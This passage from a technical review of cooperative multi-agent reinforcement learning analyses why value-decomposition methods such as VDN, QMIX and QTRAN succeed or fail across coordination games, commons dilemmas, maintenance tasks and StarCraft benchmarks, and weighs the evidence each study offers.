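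But ResQ can move agents away from the best joint action in the same way. Suppose the agents favour (A, A) and the monotonic part is 8 everywhere except at (B, C), where it is 9. The residual lowers every joint action except (A, A) to its true payoff, so the error is zero. The agents' utilities then lead them to (B, C), which pays 0. Another fit with zero error would have kept them at (A, A). Tao and colleagues prove that the best joint action is always a weakly stable point of ResQ and that no other joint action is even weakly stable.

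Agents can stay at (A, A) even if it is only weakly stable. If training has reached an exact fit that favours (A, A), the error is zero and gradient descent changes nothing. In longer games, though, the targets keep changing, and each new fit could move the agents away from (A, A). This is consistent with ResQ's unstable results in the eight-predator hunt.

### Fitting only the gain

A method that fits the team value once would need the best joint action to be its only stable point, and a strongly stable one. Tao and colleagues consider this almost impossible. Their multi-round method only needs each round to find a better joint action than the previous round did.

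The method learns an unrestricted joint value, written Q̂, and a monotonic value for each round. The first round fits Q̂ itself. Every later round fits only the gain over the previous round's choice, clipped at zero:

target for a = max(Q̂(h, a) − Q̂(h, previous choice), 0)

The agents receive the previous joint action as an input, so their utilities can change from round to round.

On the modified three-action table, with evenly spread data and exact fits, the method works as follows:

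| | Round 1 target | Round 2 target | Round 3 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| A with B or C | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| (B, B) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (C, C) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B with C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Joint action chosen** | (C, C) | (A, A) | Any |

The first round is ordinary QMIX, which chooses (C, C) for a payoff of 5. Only (A, A) has a higher payoff, so in the second round its target is 3 and the target for every other joint action is 0, including those with a payoff of −12. Without the penalties, a monotonic value function can fit the targets exactly, and both agents switch to A.

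No choice improves on 8, so all the targets in the third round are 0 and the agents could choose anything. The method therefore uses Q̂ to compare each new choice with the previous one, and stops when the value no longer rises. In this example it returns (A, A).

Starting from (B, B) would also work. The second-round targets would then be 5 for (A, A), 2 for (C, C) and 0 for the rest. Monotonic mixing can't match these exactly, but its best fit still ranks A first.

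To train the monotonic values, Tao and colleagues have the agents explore as a team instead of separately. With probability epsilon, the team takes a random joint action; otherwise every agent takes its greedy action. With three actions and an epsilon of 0.05, a team that favours the safe actions tries (A, A) once in 180 steps on average, compared with once in 3,600 if each agent explores separately.

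Under this kind of exploration, they prove that a joint action with the lowest target is never a stable point of an ideal QMIX if epsilon is small enough. They conclude that each round can only converge to an improvement. But the proof leaves open the possibility that a round doesn't converge. Suppose the gains in a two-action game are 8 for (A, A), 7 for (B, B) and 0 when the agents differ. If the team favours (B, A) and rarely explores, there are three main candidates for the next fit:

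- Ranking A first for both agents forces the value of (B, B) down to about 0, at a squared error of about 49.
- Ranking B first for both forces the value of (A, A) down to about 0, at an error of about 64.
- Ranking A first for agent 1 and B first for agent 2 gives (A, A), (B, B) and (A, B) a shared value of 5. The error is only 38.

The third fit is the best, so the team moves to (A, B), which also has a gain of 0. The same calculation with the agents reversed then moves the team back to (B, A). Real training changes the utilities gradually, so a team would probably pass through (A, A) or (B, B) and stay there. But the proof doesn't establish this, so the claimed improvement in every round is not guaranteed even with ideal fits.

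### Risk-reward games

Tao and colleagues wanted harder tests than hand-made tables, so they generated what they call risk-reward games. Each agent has a random, non-negative reward for each of its actions. The team receives the sum of the agents' rewards if they all choose matching actions, but loses that sum if even one agent deviates.

A small example has two agents. Agent 1's rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and agent 2's are 3, 4 and 5.

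| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 3 | −4 | −5 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −4 | 5 | −6 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −5 | −6 | 7 |

The generator then shuffles each agent's actions, so matching actions no longer have the same label. Each positive outcome is an equilibrium, because any agent that deviates alone turns a gain into a loss. Unlike in a stag hunt, where hunting hare is a safe choice, every action here risks a loss unless all the other agents match it.

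Actions with higher rewards are riskier because they also bring larger losses when the agents fail to match. With three agents and five actions each, two partners choosing at random will both match a given action only one time in 25. Raising an action's reward by 1 also raises the loss by 1, so it lowers the action's average payoff against such partners by 0.92. An agent that learns from averages will therefore tend to favour its lowest-reward actions.

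The number of agents and actions determines how hard the paying joint actions are to find:

| Game | Joint actions | Joint actions that pay | Chance that random partners match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 5 actions | 125 | 5 | 1 in 25 |
| 5 agents, 5 actions | 3,125 | 5 | 1 in 625 |
| 5 agents, 8 actions | 32,768 | 8 | 1 in 4,096 |

Tao and colleagues generated five random games of each size and normalised the returns so that the highest payoff is 1, the lowest positive payoff is 0, and losses fall between −1 and 0. A score of 0 therefore means the team coordinated on the least valuable matching outcome.

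| Game | Multi-round method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 5 actions | 1 in every case | QMIX and NA²Q close to 0; QTRAN and Weighted QMIX moderately positive |
| 5 agents, 5 actions | 1 in most cases | Rarely above 0 |
| 5 agents, 8 actions | Below 1, but better than the others | Lower than the multi-round method |

NA²Q is a 2023 method that Tao and colleagues class with QMIX as monotonic. In the smallest games, both methods learned to coordinate, but on an outcome close to the worst of the five rewarded ones. The preference for low-reward actions early in training may explain this. With five agents, most methods failed to coordinate on any rewarded outcome.

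Additional rounds alone don't explain the improvement. Performance fell when Tao and colleagues let the later rounds fit the original payoffs instead of the clipped gains, because a new round no longer had to improve on the last one.

Five games per size is a small sample, and the generator penalizes every failed match, which is the problem the method was designed to address. The results are good evidence that clipping helps in such games, but they don't show much about how often it would help in other kinds of games.

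### What the extra rounds require

The multi-round method depends on an accurate estimate of the joint value, Q̂. If Q̂ assigns a low value to a joint action with a high reward, no round will show a gain from choosing it. This is probably the main difficulty with five agents and eight actions each, where a random joint action has a 1 in 32,768 chance of being the best one. Tao and colleagues also attribute the decline to errors in Q̂, which the scarcity of positive rewards makes worse.

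In games this small, a program could also evaluate Q̂ for every joint action and pick the one with the highest value, which takes 125 evaluations in the smallest games and 32,768 in the largest. The multi-round search would be more useful in games with many more agents or actions than these, where checking every joint action is impractical.

The theory assumes an ideal QMIX that always finds the best monotonic fit. Real training can miss that fit, as it did on the original three-action table, so a trained team may settle on a joint action that isn't a stable point in the theory.

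The agents need both the team's previous choice and the result of the stopping test, which depends on all their histories because it uses Q̂. In a one-step game with no private information, each agent could work out the others' choices from its own copy of all the networks. In games where agents see different things, they would have to communicate or rely on a central controller, and either would give them an advantage over teams trained with VDN, QMIX or Weighted QMIX.

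Computation grows with the number of rounds. Tao and colleagues put it at K(N + 1) for K rounds and N agents, compared with N for QMIX. With their limit of three rounds and a team of five, that is 18 units instead of 5, although stopping early and reusing parts of the networks reduce the difference. In the eight-predator hunt, third rounds supplied only about 5% of the final choices, while the share from second rounds rose from 30% to nearly 50% as the penalty increased.

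## Sharing a limited resource

In a stag hunt, each agent gains by doing what the others do, but when agents share a limited resource, an agent often gains by doing the opposite. It should use little if the others already use a lot, and more if they use little. The payoff is again non-monotonic, but there may be no safe action to fall back on. Coordination is difficult because many joint actions can be equally good, and the agents have to choose their parts of the same one.

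### Gaussian squeeze

In the game Gaussian squeeze, ten agents draw on one resource. Each chooses a usage level aᵢ from 0 to 9, and each level costs agent i a fixed amount sᵢ of the resource, between 0 and 0.2. The total use is x = s₁a₁ + … + s₁₀a₁₀, and the team receives

G = x · exp(−(x − μ)² / σ²).

Here μ is the target, and σ controls how quickly the reward falls as the total moves away from it. In the simplest version, Son and colleagues set μ to 8 and σ to 1, so the reward peaks at about 8, when the total is very close to the target.

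Suppose every level costs 0.2, so the ten levels should add up to 40. The reward then depends on the tenth agent's level as follows:

| Sum of the other nine levels | Tenth agent at 0 | Tenth agent at 4 | Tenth agent at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| 36 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The agent's ranking of its levels reverses completely between the first row and the last. Good joint actions are still easy to find, because almost 4% of the ten billion possible combinations add up to exactly 40.

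Son and colleagues trained each method for a million steps and lowered epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over the first half. VDN, QMIX and both variants of QTRAN all reached the best reward, but QTRAN reached it sooner. When the agents acted at random throughout training, VDN and QMIX learned much worse policies, while QTRAN still learned nearly the same policy as before.

In the eight-predator hunt, more exploration helped QMIX. Here it hurts, and the averages that VDN learns show why. With a cost of 0.2 per level, nine agents acting at random use 8.1 on average, which is already slightly above the target. Any further use moves the expected total further away, so every agent ranks level 0 first. If all ten then choose 0, the team earns nothing. At lower costs, the agents make the opposite mistake:

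| Cost per level | Average use by nine random agents | Level that VDN ranks first | Total if all choose it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.05 | 9 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.15 | 6.08 | 9 | 13.5 | Almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent chooses the right level for partners who act at random, but those partners then stop acting at random.

As exploration declines, an agent's averages increasingly reflect what its partners have settled on. A higher level starts to look better if the total is too low, and a lower one if it is too high. With a single peak, a series of small changes by individual agents can bring the team close to the target from almost any starting point. Several agents may correct the same error at once and overshoot, but gradual training limits this.

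### A second target that is easier to reach

Son and colleagues also tested a version with two targets, whose rewards are added together. One peak is still at 8, but it is narrower (σ = 0.5). The other is at 5 and wider (σ = 1). The formula gives a reward of about 8.0 at the first peak and 5.0 at the second. In this version, all agents used the same amount of the resource per level.

VDN and QMIX settled on the lower peak. Both variants of QTRAN earned much more, and QTRAN-alt was the more stable of the two.

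The lower peak resembles the hare in a stag hunt, because any agent that moves away from it on its own reduces the reward. Suppose each level adds 0.1 to the total. A team acting at random then has a total within 1 of the lower target about two-thirds of the time, but comes within 0.5 of the higher one only about once in 3,100 steps. To earn more than it does at the lower peak, a team needs a total of about 7.7, so at least three agents must raise their levels at the same step. Between the two peaks, the reward drops to about 0.24. Hill-climbing by one agent at a time solved the version with one target, but in this version it keeps the team at the lower peak.

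QTRAN's joint value is unrestricted, so it can represent both peaks. Its network may also suit Gaussian squeeze particularly well, because the network sums the agents' features and the game's reward depends only on a weighted sum of their actions.

### Two agents that must choose differently

The smallest game in which agents must divide roles has two agents and two actions. The team earns 1 if the agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) call this the XOR game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. XOR is the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

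If both agents act at random, each action earns 0.5 on average. VDN's best-fitting sum is therefore 0.5 for every joint action, which gives neither agent a reason to prefer A or B. After training, small errors in the utilities determine which action each agent takes.

QMIX has four equally good fits. Two of them give the correct value of 1 to one of the best joint actions and 1/3 to everything else. The other two give 2/3 to three joint actions and 0 to the fourth. The table shows one fit of each kind:

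| Joint action | True reward | VDN | QMIX, first kind | QMIX, second kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| (A, B) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| (B, A) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| (B, B) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Squared error** | | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Agents choose** | | Undecided | (A, B) | (A, A) |

In the last column, three joint actions tie for the highest team value, but each agent's utility is higher for A, so they choose (A, A) and earn 0. Rashid and colleagues' matching game, an earlier example of a projection with several solutions, is the same game with one agent's actions relabelled. Rashid and colleagues mention only the two fits that lead to a best joint action, so QMIX can do worse in this game than their account suggests.

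Fu and colleagues prove that no method satisfying IGM can represent these rewards exactly. If one could, (A, B) and (B, A) would both maximize the team value. But if agent 1 had a higher utility for A, agent 1 would play A in every best joint action under IGM, which rules out (B, A). A higher utility for B would rule out (A, B), and the same argument applies to agent 2. So both agents must be indifferent, but then all four joint actions would be best under IGM, including the two that earn 0.

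The proof depends on a strict reading of IGM, in which the agents' highest-valued actions must produce every best joint action, not just one. This matters for QPLEX, which can rank (A, B) highest with a value of 1 and bring the value of (B, A) arbitrarily close to 1 by shrinking the weights on the advantages for (B, A). VDN and QMIX can't get this close, because their errors are at least 1 and 2/3 respectively. Fu and colleagues fitted all three methods to evenly spread data, with six runs each, and none reached an error of zero.

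A team can also earn the full reward without representing all the rewards. Suppose both agents favour A and exploration is low. B then has the higher average reward for each of them. If one agent switches first, its partner does best by staying with A, and the team has solved the game. If both switch together, they have the same problem at (B, B). Separate networks with different starting values will rarely switch at the same moment, but a replay buffer adds a delay because it still contains steps from before the first switch. VDN could therefore alternate between (A, A) and (B, B) for a while. Fu and colleagues' proof doesn't show whether it would eventually stop at a best joint action.

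### Why policy gradients can solve it

A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and doesn't need to represent the reward of every joint action. Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose A. The expected reward is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

The reward changes at a rate of 1 − 2q as p rises and 1 − 2p as q rises. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.45, p rises. Once p is above 0.5, q falls, which makes p rise faster. Eventually, agent 1 always plays A and agent 2 always plays B. At p = q = 0.5, both rates are zero, but this is a saddle point, and random variation in training soon moves the agents away from it.

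Fu and colleagues prove that agents with individual policies can learn a best joint action in this way, but that two agents sharing one policy cannot. If both choose A with the same probability α, they choose different actions with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most one half. Agents that always take their highest-valued action do even worse if their utilities come from the same network and the same input, because they always make the same choice and earn 0. Giving the network each agent's identity as an extra input removes this restriction.

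Policy gradients solve this game because it has no poor stable outcome. Whenever the agents choose the same action, either can improve the reward by switching alone. In a stag hunt, the same kind of step-by-step improvement keeps a team that favours hares hunting them.

Fu and colleagues tested a longer version of the problem in a grid game called Bridge. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places, so one has to wait while the other crosses. At every step, each agent receives a penalty in proportion to its distance from its goal. The results below are averages over three runs:

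| Method | Final reward |
|---|---|
| QPLEX | −1.48 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| Policy gradient, one shared policy | −0.64 |
| Policy gradient, shared network with agent identity | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, separate policies | −0.48 |
| Best possible | −0.48 |

Results for QMIX and QPLEX also varied much more between runs. With so few runs, the exact averages are unreliable, but the policy-gradient methods with agent-specific policies reached the best possible reward with almost no variation.

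Agents with separate policies learn only one of the best joint actions. To learn more of them, Fu and colleagues had the agents choose in sequence, with each seeing the choices made before its own. In their test, four agents had four actions each, and the team earned a reward only if all the agents chose differently, as they do in 24 of the 256 joint actions. Agents with separate policies settled on one of the 24, while agents that chose in sequence used all of them. This variety could be useful with unfamiliar partners, but choosing in sequence requires the agents to communicate at every step.

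### Six agents and a flat average

In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) fitted VDN to several larger games of this kind, each with six agents and two actions. They used 100,000 random joint actions and repeated each fit ten times. They also tried a method that learns a payoff table for every pair of agents, as in a fully connected coordination graph.

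| Game | Team reward | Best possible | VDN | Tables for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Size of the smaller group after the agents split between two actions | 3 | 1.3 on average | 3 |
| Telegram | 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Radio islands | 2 for each clear broadcast, −1 for each one with interference | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the dispersion game, neither action is better against random partners, so VDN's best fit gives all 64 joint actions the same value, 2.06, which is the average reward. This fit has a mean squared error of 0.62, which matches the error Castellini and colleagues report. Because these values are equal, the agents' choices are arbitrary. VDN's average reward of 1.3 is lower than the 2.06 that random choices would earn, but its results varied a lot between runs.

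In the telegram game, VDN wrongly assigns a higher value to staying idle than to sending a telegram. Sending earns a reward only if the other five agents stay idle, which happens one time in 32 when they act at random. Staying idle earns a reward if exactly one of the other five sends, which is five times as likely. Every agent therefore stays idle, and they earn no reward.

Castellini and colleagues didn't test QMIX, but QMIX's best fit to evenly spread data makes the same mistake. It gives the same value, 36/7 (about 5.1), to the six best joint actions and to the one where nobody sends. Its squared error is about 31, compared with 98 for the best fit in which one agent ranks sending first.

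The radio game places six islands on a 2 × 3 grid, where neighbours interfere with each other. The best plan is for three islands to broadcast in a chequerboard pattern. When the other islands act randomly, broadcasting brings a penalty more often than a reward and also spoils the neighbours' broadcasts, so with VDN every island stays silent. Reducing exploration during training would probably get the islands to start broadcasting, because one island broadcasting alone earns 2. The team might still get stuck at a reward of 4, with two diagonally opposite corners broadcasting, because any third island would interfere with one of them and neither corner gains by falling silent.

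VDN did much better in a firefighting game, where it identified 700 of 779 best joint actions. In this game, two agents at the same burning house earned a reward of 3, instead of the 4 they would earn at separate fires. A second firefighter at a house still adds to the reward, whereas a second telegram reduces it to zero.

### Repairing one component or both

Some engineering systems contain spare components, so one can fail without stopping the system. If several have failed, the agents that maintain them need to agree on which to repair. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-step game in which two components have failed and the system needs only one of them to work.

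As an example, let the repairs cost 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2, and let a system failure cost 10. With evenly spread data, the best fits are:

| Joint action | True reward | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both repair | −3 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Only agent 1 repairs | −1 | −3.5 | −2 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | −2 | −4.5 | −2 |
| Neither repairs | −10 | −7.5 | −10 |

Both methods lead the agents to repair both components, at a cost of 3 instead of 1. Bhustali and colleagues prove that VDN does this whenever a failure costs more than twice as much as either repair. VDN would rank the actions the same way if the system needed both components, and in that case that ranking would be correct.

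Their argument about QMIX shows only that it cannot represent the rewards exactly. In the example, QMIX's best fit has a squared error of 2, while the best fit that leads only agent 1 to repair has an error of 32, so minimising the error rules out that outcome. As in the XOR game, the agents' utilities break the three-way tie, here in favour of repairing.

The second repair is insurance against the partner doing nothing. Under VDN's averaging, an agent favours repair when it costs less than a failure multiplied by the probability that its partner does nothing. If both agents favour repair and explore with epsilon-greedy, that probability is half of epsilon. As exploration declines, agent 2 stops favouring repair once epsilon falls below 0.4. Agent 1 would stop only below 0.2, but it continues because its partner usually does nothing by then. In this example, VDN should therefore reach the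 best joint action if exploration declines slowly enough. With equal repair costs, both agents would have a reason to stop at the same time, as in the XOR game.

Bhustali and colleagues also tested longer maintenance tasks with four components, one agent for each. An agent could inspect its component, repair it or do nothing, and it saw only its own component's estimated condition. The system needed one, two, three or all four components to work. Because the tasks were small, a central planner with access to all the information could calculate a near-optimal policy for comparison. The table shows how much more the best of ten trained teams cost:

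| Components that must work | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| All four | About 0% | About 0% |
| Three | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Two | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| One | 15.4% | 12.5% |

The losses grew with the number of spare components but were modest compared with those in the hunts, where VDN and QMIX often earned nothing. Even with three spares, both methods cost much less than the best fixed maintenance rule, which cost 39% more than the planner.

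Value decomposition explains only part of the gap. The average loss across all methods whose agents chose separately rose from 0.3% with no spares to 10.3% with three. One of these methods lost 6.8% even though it gave every agent the full information. The smallest loss for agents with only local information was 6.3%, achieved by separate policies trained with a shared value estimate. When only one component had to work, the policy-based methods mostly did better than VDN and QMIX, although one of them lost 14.9%. This fits Fu and colleagues' argument that separate policies can be better at dividing roles.

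The problem persisted as exploration declined. Epsilon ended at 0.005 for VDN and QMIX, so agents had little reason left to guard against random mistakes by their partners. The longer tasks add uncertainty about each component's condition and the timing of repairs. Some teams incurred excess costs by repairing too often, others by inspecting at the wrong times or accepting too much risk.

### Commons games and individual rewards

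Sharing a resource becomes a different problem when each agent keeps what it takes, because an agent can then gain from overuse while the group loses. Fisheries and grazing land are common examples. Suppose that picking an apple gives an agent a reward of 1 now but prevents three apples from growing later. If twelve agents are equally likely to pick those later apples, the agent expects to lose only 0.25 of its own reward by picking now, so it picks. With a summed reward, the agent would compare a gain of 1 with a loss of 3 and leave the apple.

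*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studied this conflict in an orchard where apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. Once agents pick every apple in an area, none grows there again until the next episode. Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network and received its own reward.

Training went through three phases. At first the agents moved almost at random, and enough apples remained for the orchard to recover. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard about halfway through an episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest recovered because the agents increasingly hit each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. With fewer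 agents harvesting at any one time, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable.

An agent alone in the orchard learned to harvest sustainably, so the difficulty comes from sharing the apples, not from the delay before they grow back. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports good outcomes in all five runs with groups of two to four agents in a similar game, but it also describes equilibria where the agents eat everything.

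Agents built on language models have related problems. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested several recent models in two games with individual rewards, one set in an orchard and one in which agents had to clean up pollution before apples could grow. None of the models fully solved either game. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning, while GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less. After a successful trial, some agents explicitly decided to rely on others to clean.

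### VDN in a commons game

Tests of value decomposition on commons games seem to be rare. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared VDN with other algorithms on nine games, but did not include QMIX or QTRAN.

Summing the agents' rewards into a common reward made a large difference in the orchard games, even without value decomposition. In the open orchard, PPO agents earned a return of 67 with individual rewards and 420 with a common reward. VDN also did better than PPO with individual rewards in all three orchard games. In the open orchard, VDN agents left about 21 apples on the map, compared with 24 for PPO with a common reward and fewer than one for PPO with individual rewards.

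VDN did badly in Clean Up, where apples grow only if at least three agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Its agents cleaned about 14 patches of water, while PPO agents cleaned 9 with individual rewards and 110 with a common reward. An agent that starts cleaning alone gives up time in the orchard for nothing, like a lone stag hunter.

A common reward may also make it hard for an agent to tell whether its own cleaning helped. In Clean Up, PPO earned 970 with a fully common reward, 1,780 when agents gave their partners' rewards half as much weight as their own, and 0 with individual rewards alone. VDN divides the team reward among agents, which should reduce this difficulty, but that evidently wasn't enough in Clean Up.

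Guo and colleagues attribute VDN's weak results in the harder games to its sum of utilities, which cannot represent complex interactions. This is plausible for a task that needs at least three cleaners, but VDN also explores and learns differently from PPO. Training QMIX and QTRAN on Clean Up with VDN's exploration schedule would better test whether the sum causes the weak results.

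## StarCraft, football and foraging, where the methods often do well

In a set of StarCraft II battles, the most popular test for cooperating agents, an agent that acts alone seldom loses as much as it would in Clean Up. In 2020, Rashid and colleagues described QMIX's results on these battles as state-of-the-art, but wrote in the same paper that QMIX can't solve tasks that need significant coordination within a single step.

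### Why one action seldom matters much

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge has 14 battle scenarios. Each agent controls one unit, sees the area around it, and fights alongside its teammates against an army run by the game's built-in AI. The team earns rewards for damaging enemies, killing them and winning.

Tao and colleagues use the example of a battle between three Stalkers, controlled by the agents, and five Zealots. Each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, so damage is worth up to 750. Killing all five adds 50 and winning adds 200, for a maximum return of 1,000. Three quarters of that comes from damage, which the team earns in many small amounts. A unit that makes a poor choice in one step loses the damage it would have done in that step, and the battle usually continues much as before.

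Winning in StarCraft often depends on several units firing at the same enemy, which seems like a stag hunt. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with two agents and three enemies, one of which, enemy A, is already weakened. The numbers are made up to show relative advantages, and an added last column gives each action's average against a random partner.

| | Partner attacks A | Partner attacks B | Partner attacks C | Partner doesn't attack | Average |
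|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.88 |
| **Attack B** | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.78 |
| **Attack C** | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.78 |
| **Don't attack** | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.23 |

This payoff is non-monotonic, because the best reply to A is A and to B is B. But averaging gives the right answer because attacking A has the highest average payoff. VDN therefore chooses A for both agents, as does QMIX's best fit to evenly spread data.

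This game is easier than the hunts for two reasons. Attacking is better than holding back even if the partner does nothing, so an agent risks nothing by attacking alone. The worse stable outcomes are also nearly as good as the best one. If both agents settle on B, they get 2 instead of 2.2.

The reward scheme matters more here than StarCraft itself. Son and colleagues penalised damage to the team's own units, and in the hardest of these battles QMIX's agents learned to run away.

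### Playing from the time step alone

A high score in these battles is also weaker evidence of coordination than it seems. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2023) used QMIX and MAPPO to train agents that could observe only the current time step and their own identity. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO in which a value estimate based on the full state guides separate policies. Agents with such limited observations can only learn a schedule of actions, such as moving left at step 5 and firing at step 6.

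In four scenarios, the blind MAPPO agents did as well as agents that could see. In others they did worse but still won often. There were only four scenarios in which neither method learned a good blind policy:

- five Marines against six
- six Hydralisks against eight Zealots
- three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots
- "corridor", where six Zealots must block a narrow passage to hold off 24 Zerglings.

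Ellis and colleagues also trained a network to predict the team values that QMIX had learned, with every feature of the battle hidden from it. For most of an episode, its typical error was only 5–10% of the average value. The battles start the same way each time and vary little afterwards, so the time step reveals most of what is happening.

The agents may still have needed to coordinate. Every one-step matrix game can be played without observing anything, and VDN and QMIX fail completely on some of them. But since a learned, fixed sequence of actions is enough to do well in many scenarios, a high win rate isn't evidence that agents respond to what their teammates are doing.

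The newer benchmark, SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions, so such scripts no longer work, but it keeps the old reward scheme. Tao and colleagues found that their multi-round method had only slightly higher returns than QMIX on SMACv2 and about the same win rates, which they attribute to payoffs that are still nearly monotonic. SMACv2 is therefore a better test of whether agents use their observations, but a weak test of whether they can cooperate in a stag hunt.

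### The case for keeping monotonic mixing

If payoffs are nearly monotonic, a method that assumes so has less to learn. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly. (They are not the group that later removed the constraint from QMIX.)

They needed a method that works with or without the constraint, so they used QMIX's mixing network only to evaluate joint actions, while separate policy networks chose the actions. This method doesn't depend on IGM, so removing the absolute value that keeps the weights non-negative changes only the constraint. The constrained version learned considerably better in StarCraft and in a task where three predators chase a faster prey. The constraint also sped up learning when they repeated the test with a method that mixes state values instead of action values.

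They also suspected that many published improvements over QMIX came from implementation details. Papers disagreed about the same methods, with QPLEX beating QMIX in one and losing to it in another. So they searched for good settings for each method on two of the battles, then ran all the methods on nine hard scenarios. The table shows median win rates for six of these scenarios and averages over all nine.

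| Battle | QMIX before tuning | QMIX | VDN | QPLEX | Weighted QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 84% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Corridor | 0% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 0% | 84% | 87% | 78% | 78% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 3% | 75% | 43% | 68% | 6% |
| Mixed infantry (MMM2) | 98% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 23% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
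| **Average of nine** | 58% | 94% | 90% | 92% | 64% |

(The paper's own averages, such as 94.9% for QMIX and 67.4% for Weighted QMIX, also count a predator hunt.)

Tuning raised QMIX's average by 36 percentage points, far more than the gap between QMIX and QPLEX. Without it, QMIX would have looked like the worst method in the table. Tuning QMIX separately for each battle raised its win rates further, to 93% for the Hydralisks and 85% for the Stalkers and Zealots.

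Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX on corridor, but only by 96% to 100%. Its low average comes almost entirely from three other battles.

Hu, Harding and colleagues conclude that performance falls as the monotonicity constraint weakens. The table is weak support for this, because VDN has the tightest constraint of the four methods but came third, and QPLEX, which can represent far more than QMIX, was only about two points behind QMIX. The methods also differ in many other ways. The tests that switched the constraint on and off are better evidence, and they show that the constraint can speed up learning in tasks of this kind.

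They also state that QMIX can represent any "purely cooperative" task. The term must exclude some tasks with a team reward, since QMIX can't represent the three-action table with its penalty for acting alone. They class that table as competitive, even though both agents always receive the same reward. Their predator hunts rewarded captures and apparently had no penalty for failed attempts. QMIX also did well under these conditions in the eight-predator game.

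### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Tao and colleagues compared seven methods on the original StarCraft benchmark. They counted how often each had the best or worst final win rate, treating differences of up to five percentage points as ties.

| Method | Scenarios where it was best | Scenarios where it was worst |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round method | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
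| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

NA²Q and QMIX, both monotonic, did better than most of the methods designed to overcome the limits of monotonic mixing. This order is almost the opposite of what we would expect from the penalty games.

The multi-round method came out ahead, but a single-round version did nearly as well in these battles, so the advantage probably didn't come from escaping poor joint actions. Tao and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to the extra information agents get from seeing their teammates' previous choices, which QMIX's agents don't see. In the particularly hard battle with six Hydralisks, the multi-round method and QMIX performed similarly.

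Tao and colleagues give three reasons why Weighted QMIX did badly. Its unrestricted network barely distinguishes between actions, its low weights discard useful data, and separate exploration by each agent keeps the team near its current choice. When they replaced the network and had the agents explore as a team, the win rate rose in the battle between Stalkers and Zealots. Implementation also seems to matter. Weighted QMIX did poorly in their tests of that battle and of five Marines against six, but the tuned version from 2021 had win rates of 100% and 90% respectively, the same as QMIX.

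Hu, Cui and colleagues reached a different conclusion about monotonic mixing in 2025. Their unconstrained network outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN in three StarCraft battles: three Stalkers against five Zealots, corridor, and the mixed battle of Stalkers and Zealots. It also outperformed them in three tasks from Google Research Football, a simulated football game: a three-player attack against a defender and a goalkeeper, an easy counterattack, and a hard counterattack.

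The curiosity bonus and SARSA-style targets helped the unconstrained network. Neither consistently improved ordinary QMIX, so the bonus alone doesn't explain the result. But the unconstrained network did very badly in the mixed battle without either addition, and Hu, Cui and colleagues accept that the constraint is useful in most cases. The full method also learned more slowly than QMIX with five Marines against six and in the mixed infantry battle, though its final performance was about the same.

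The StarCraft results are also less impressive compared with those from 2021, when tuned QMIX won 100% of games in two of the three battles and up to 85% in the third. A method can still improve on that by learning faster, but beating a weaker version of QMIX doesn't show that monotonic mixing was limiting its performance. The football results don't have this problem, although they cover only three tasks with five runs each.

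### Foraging for food that needs several agents

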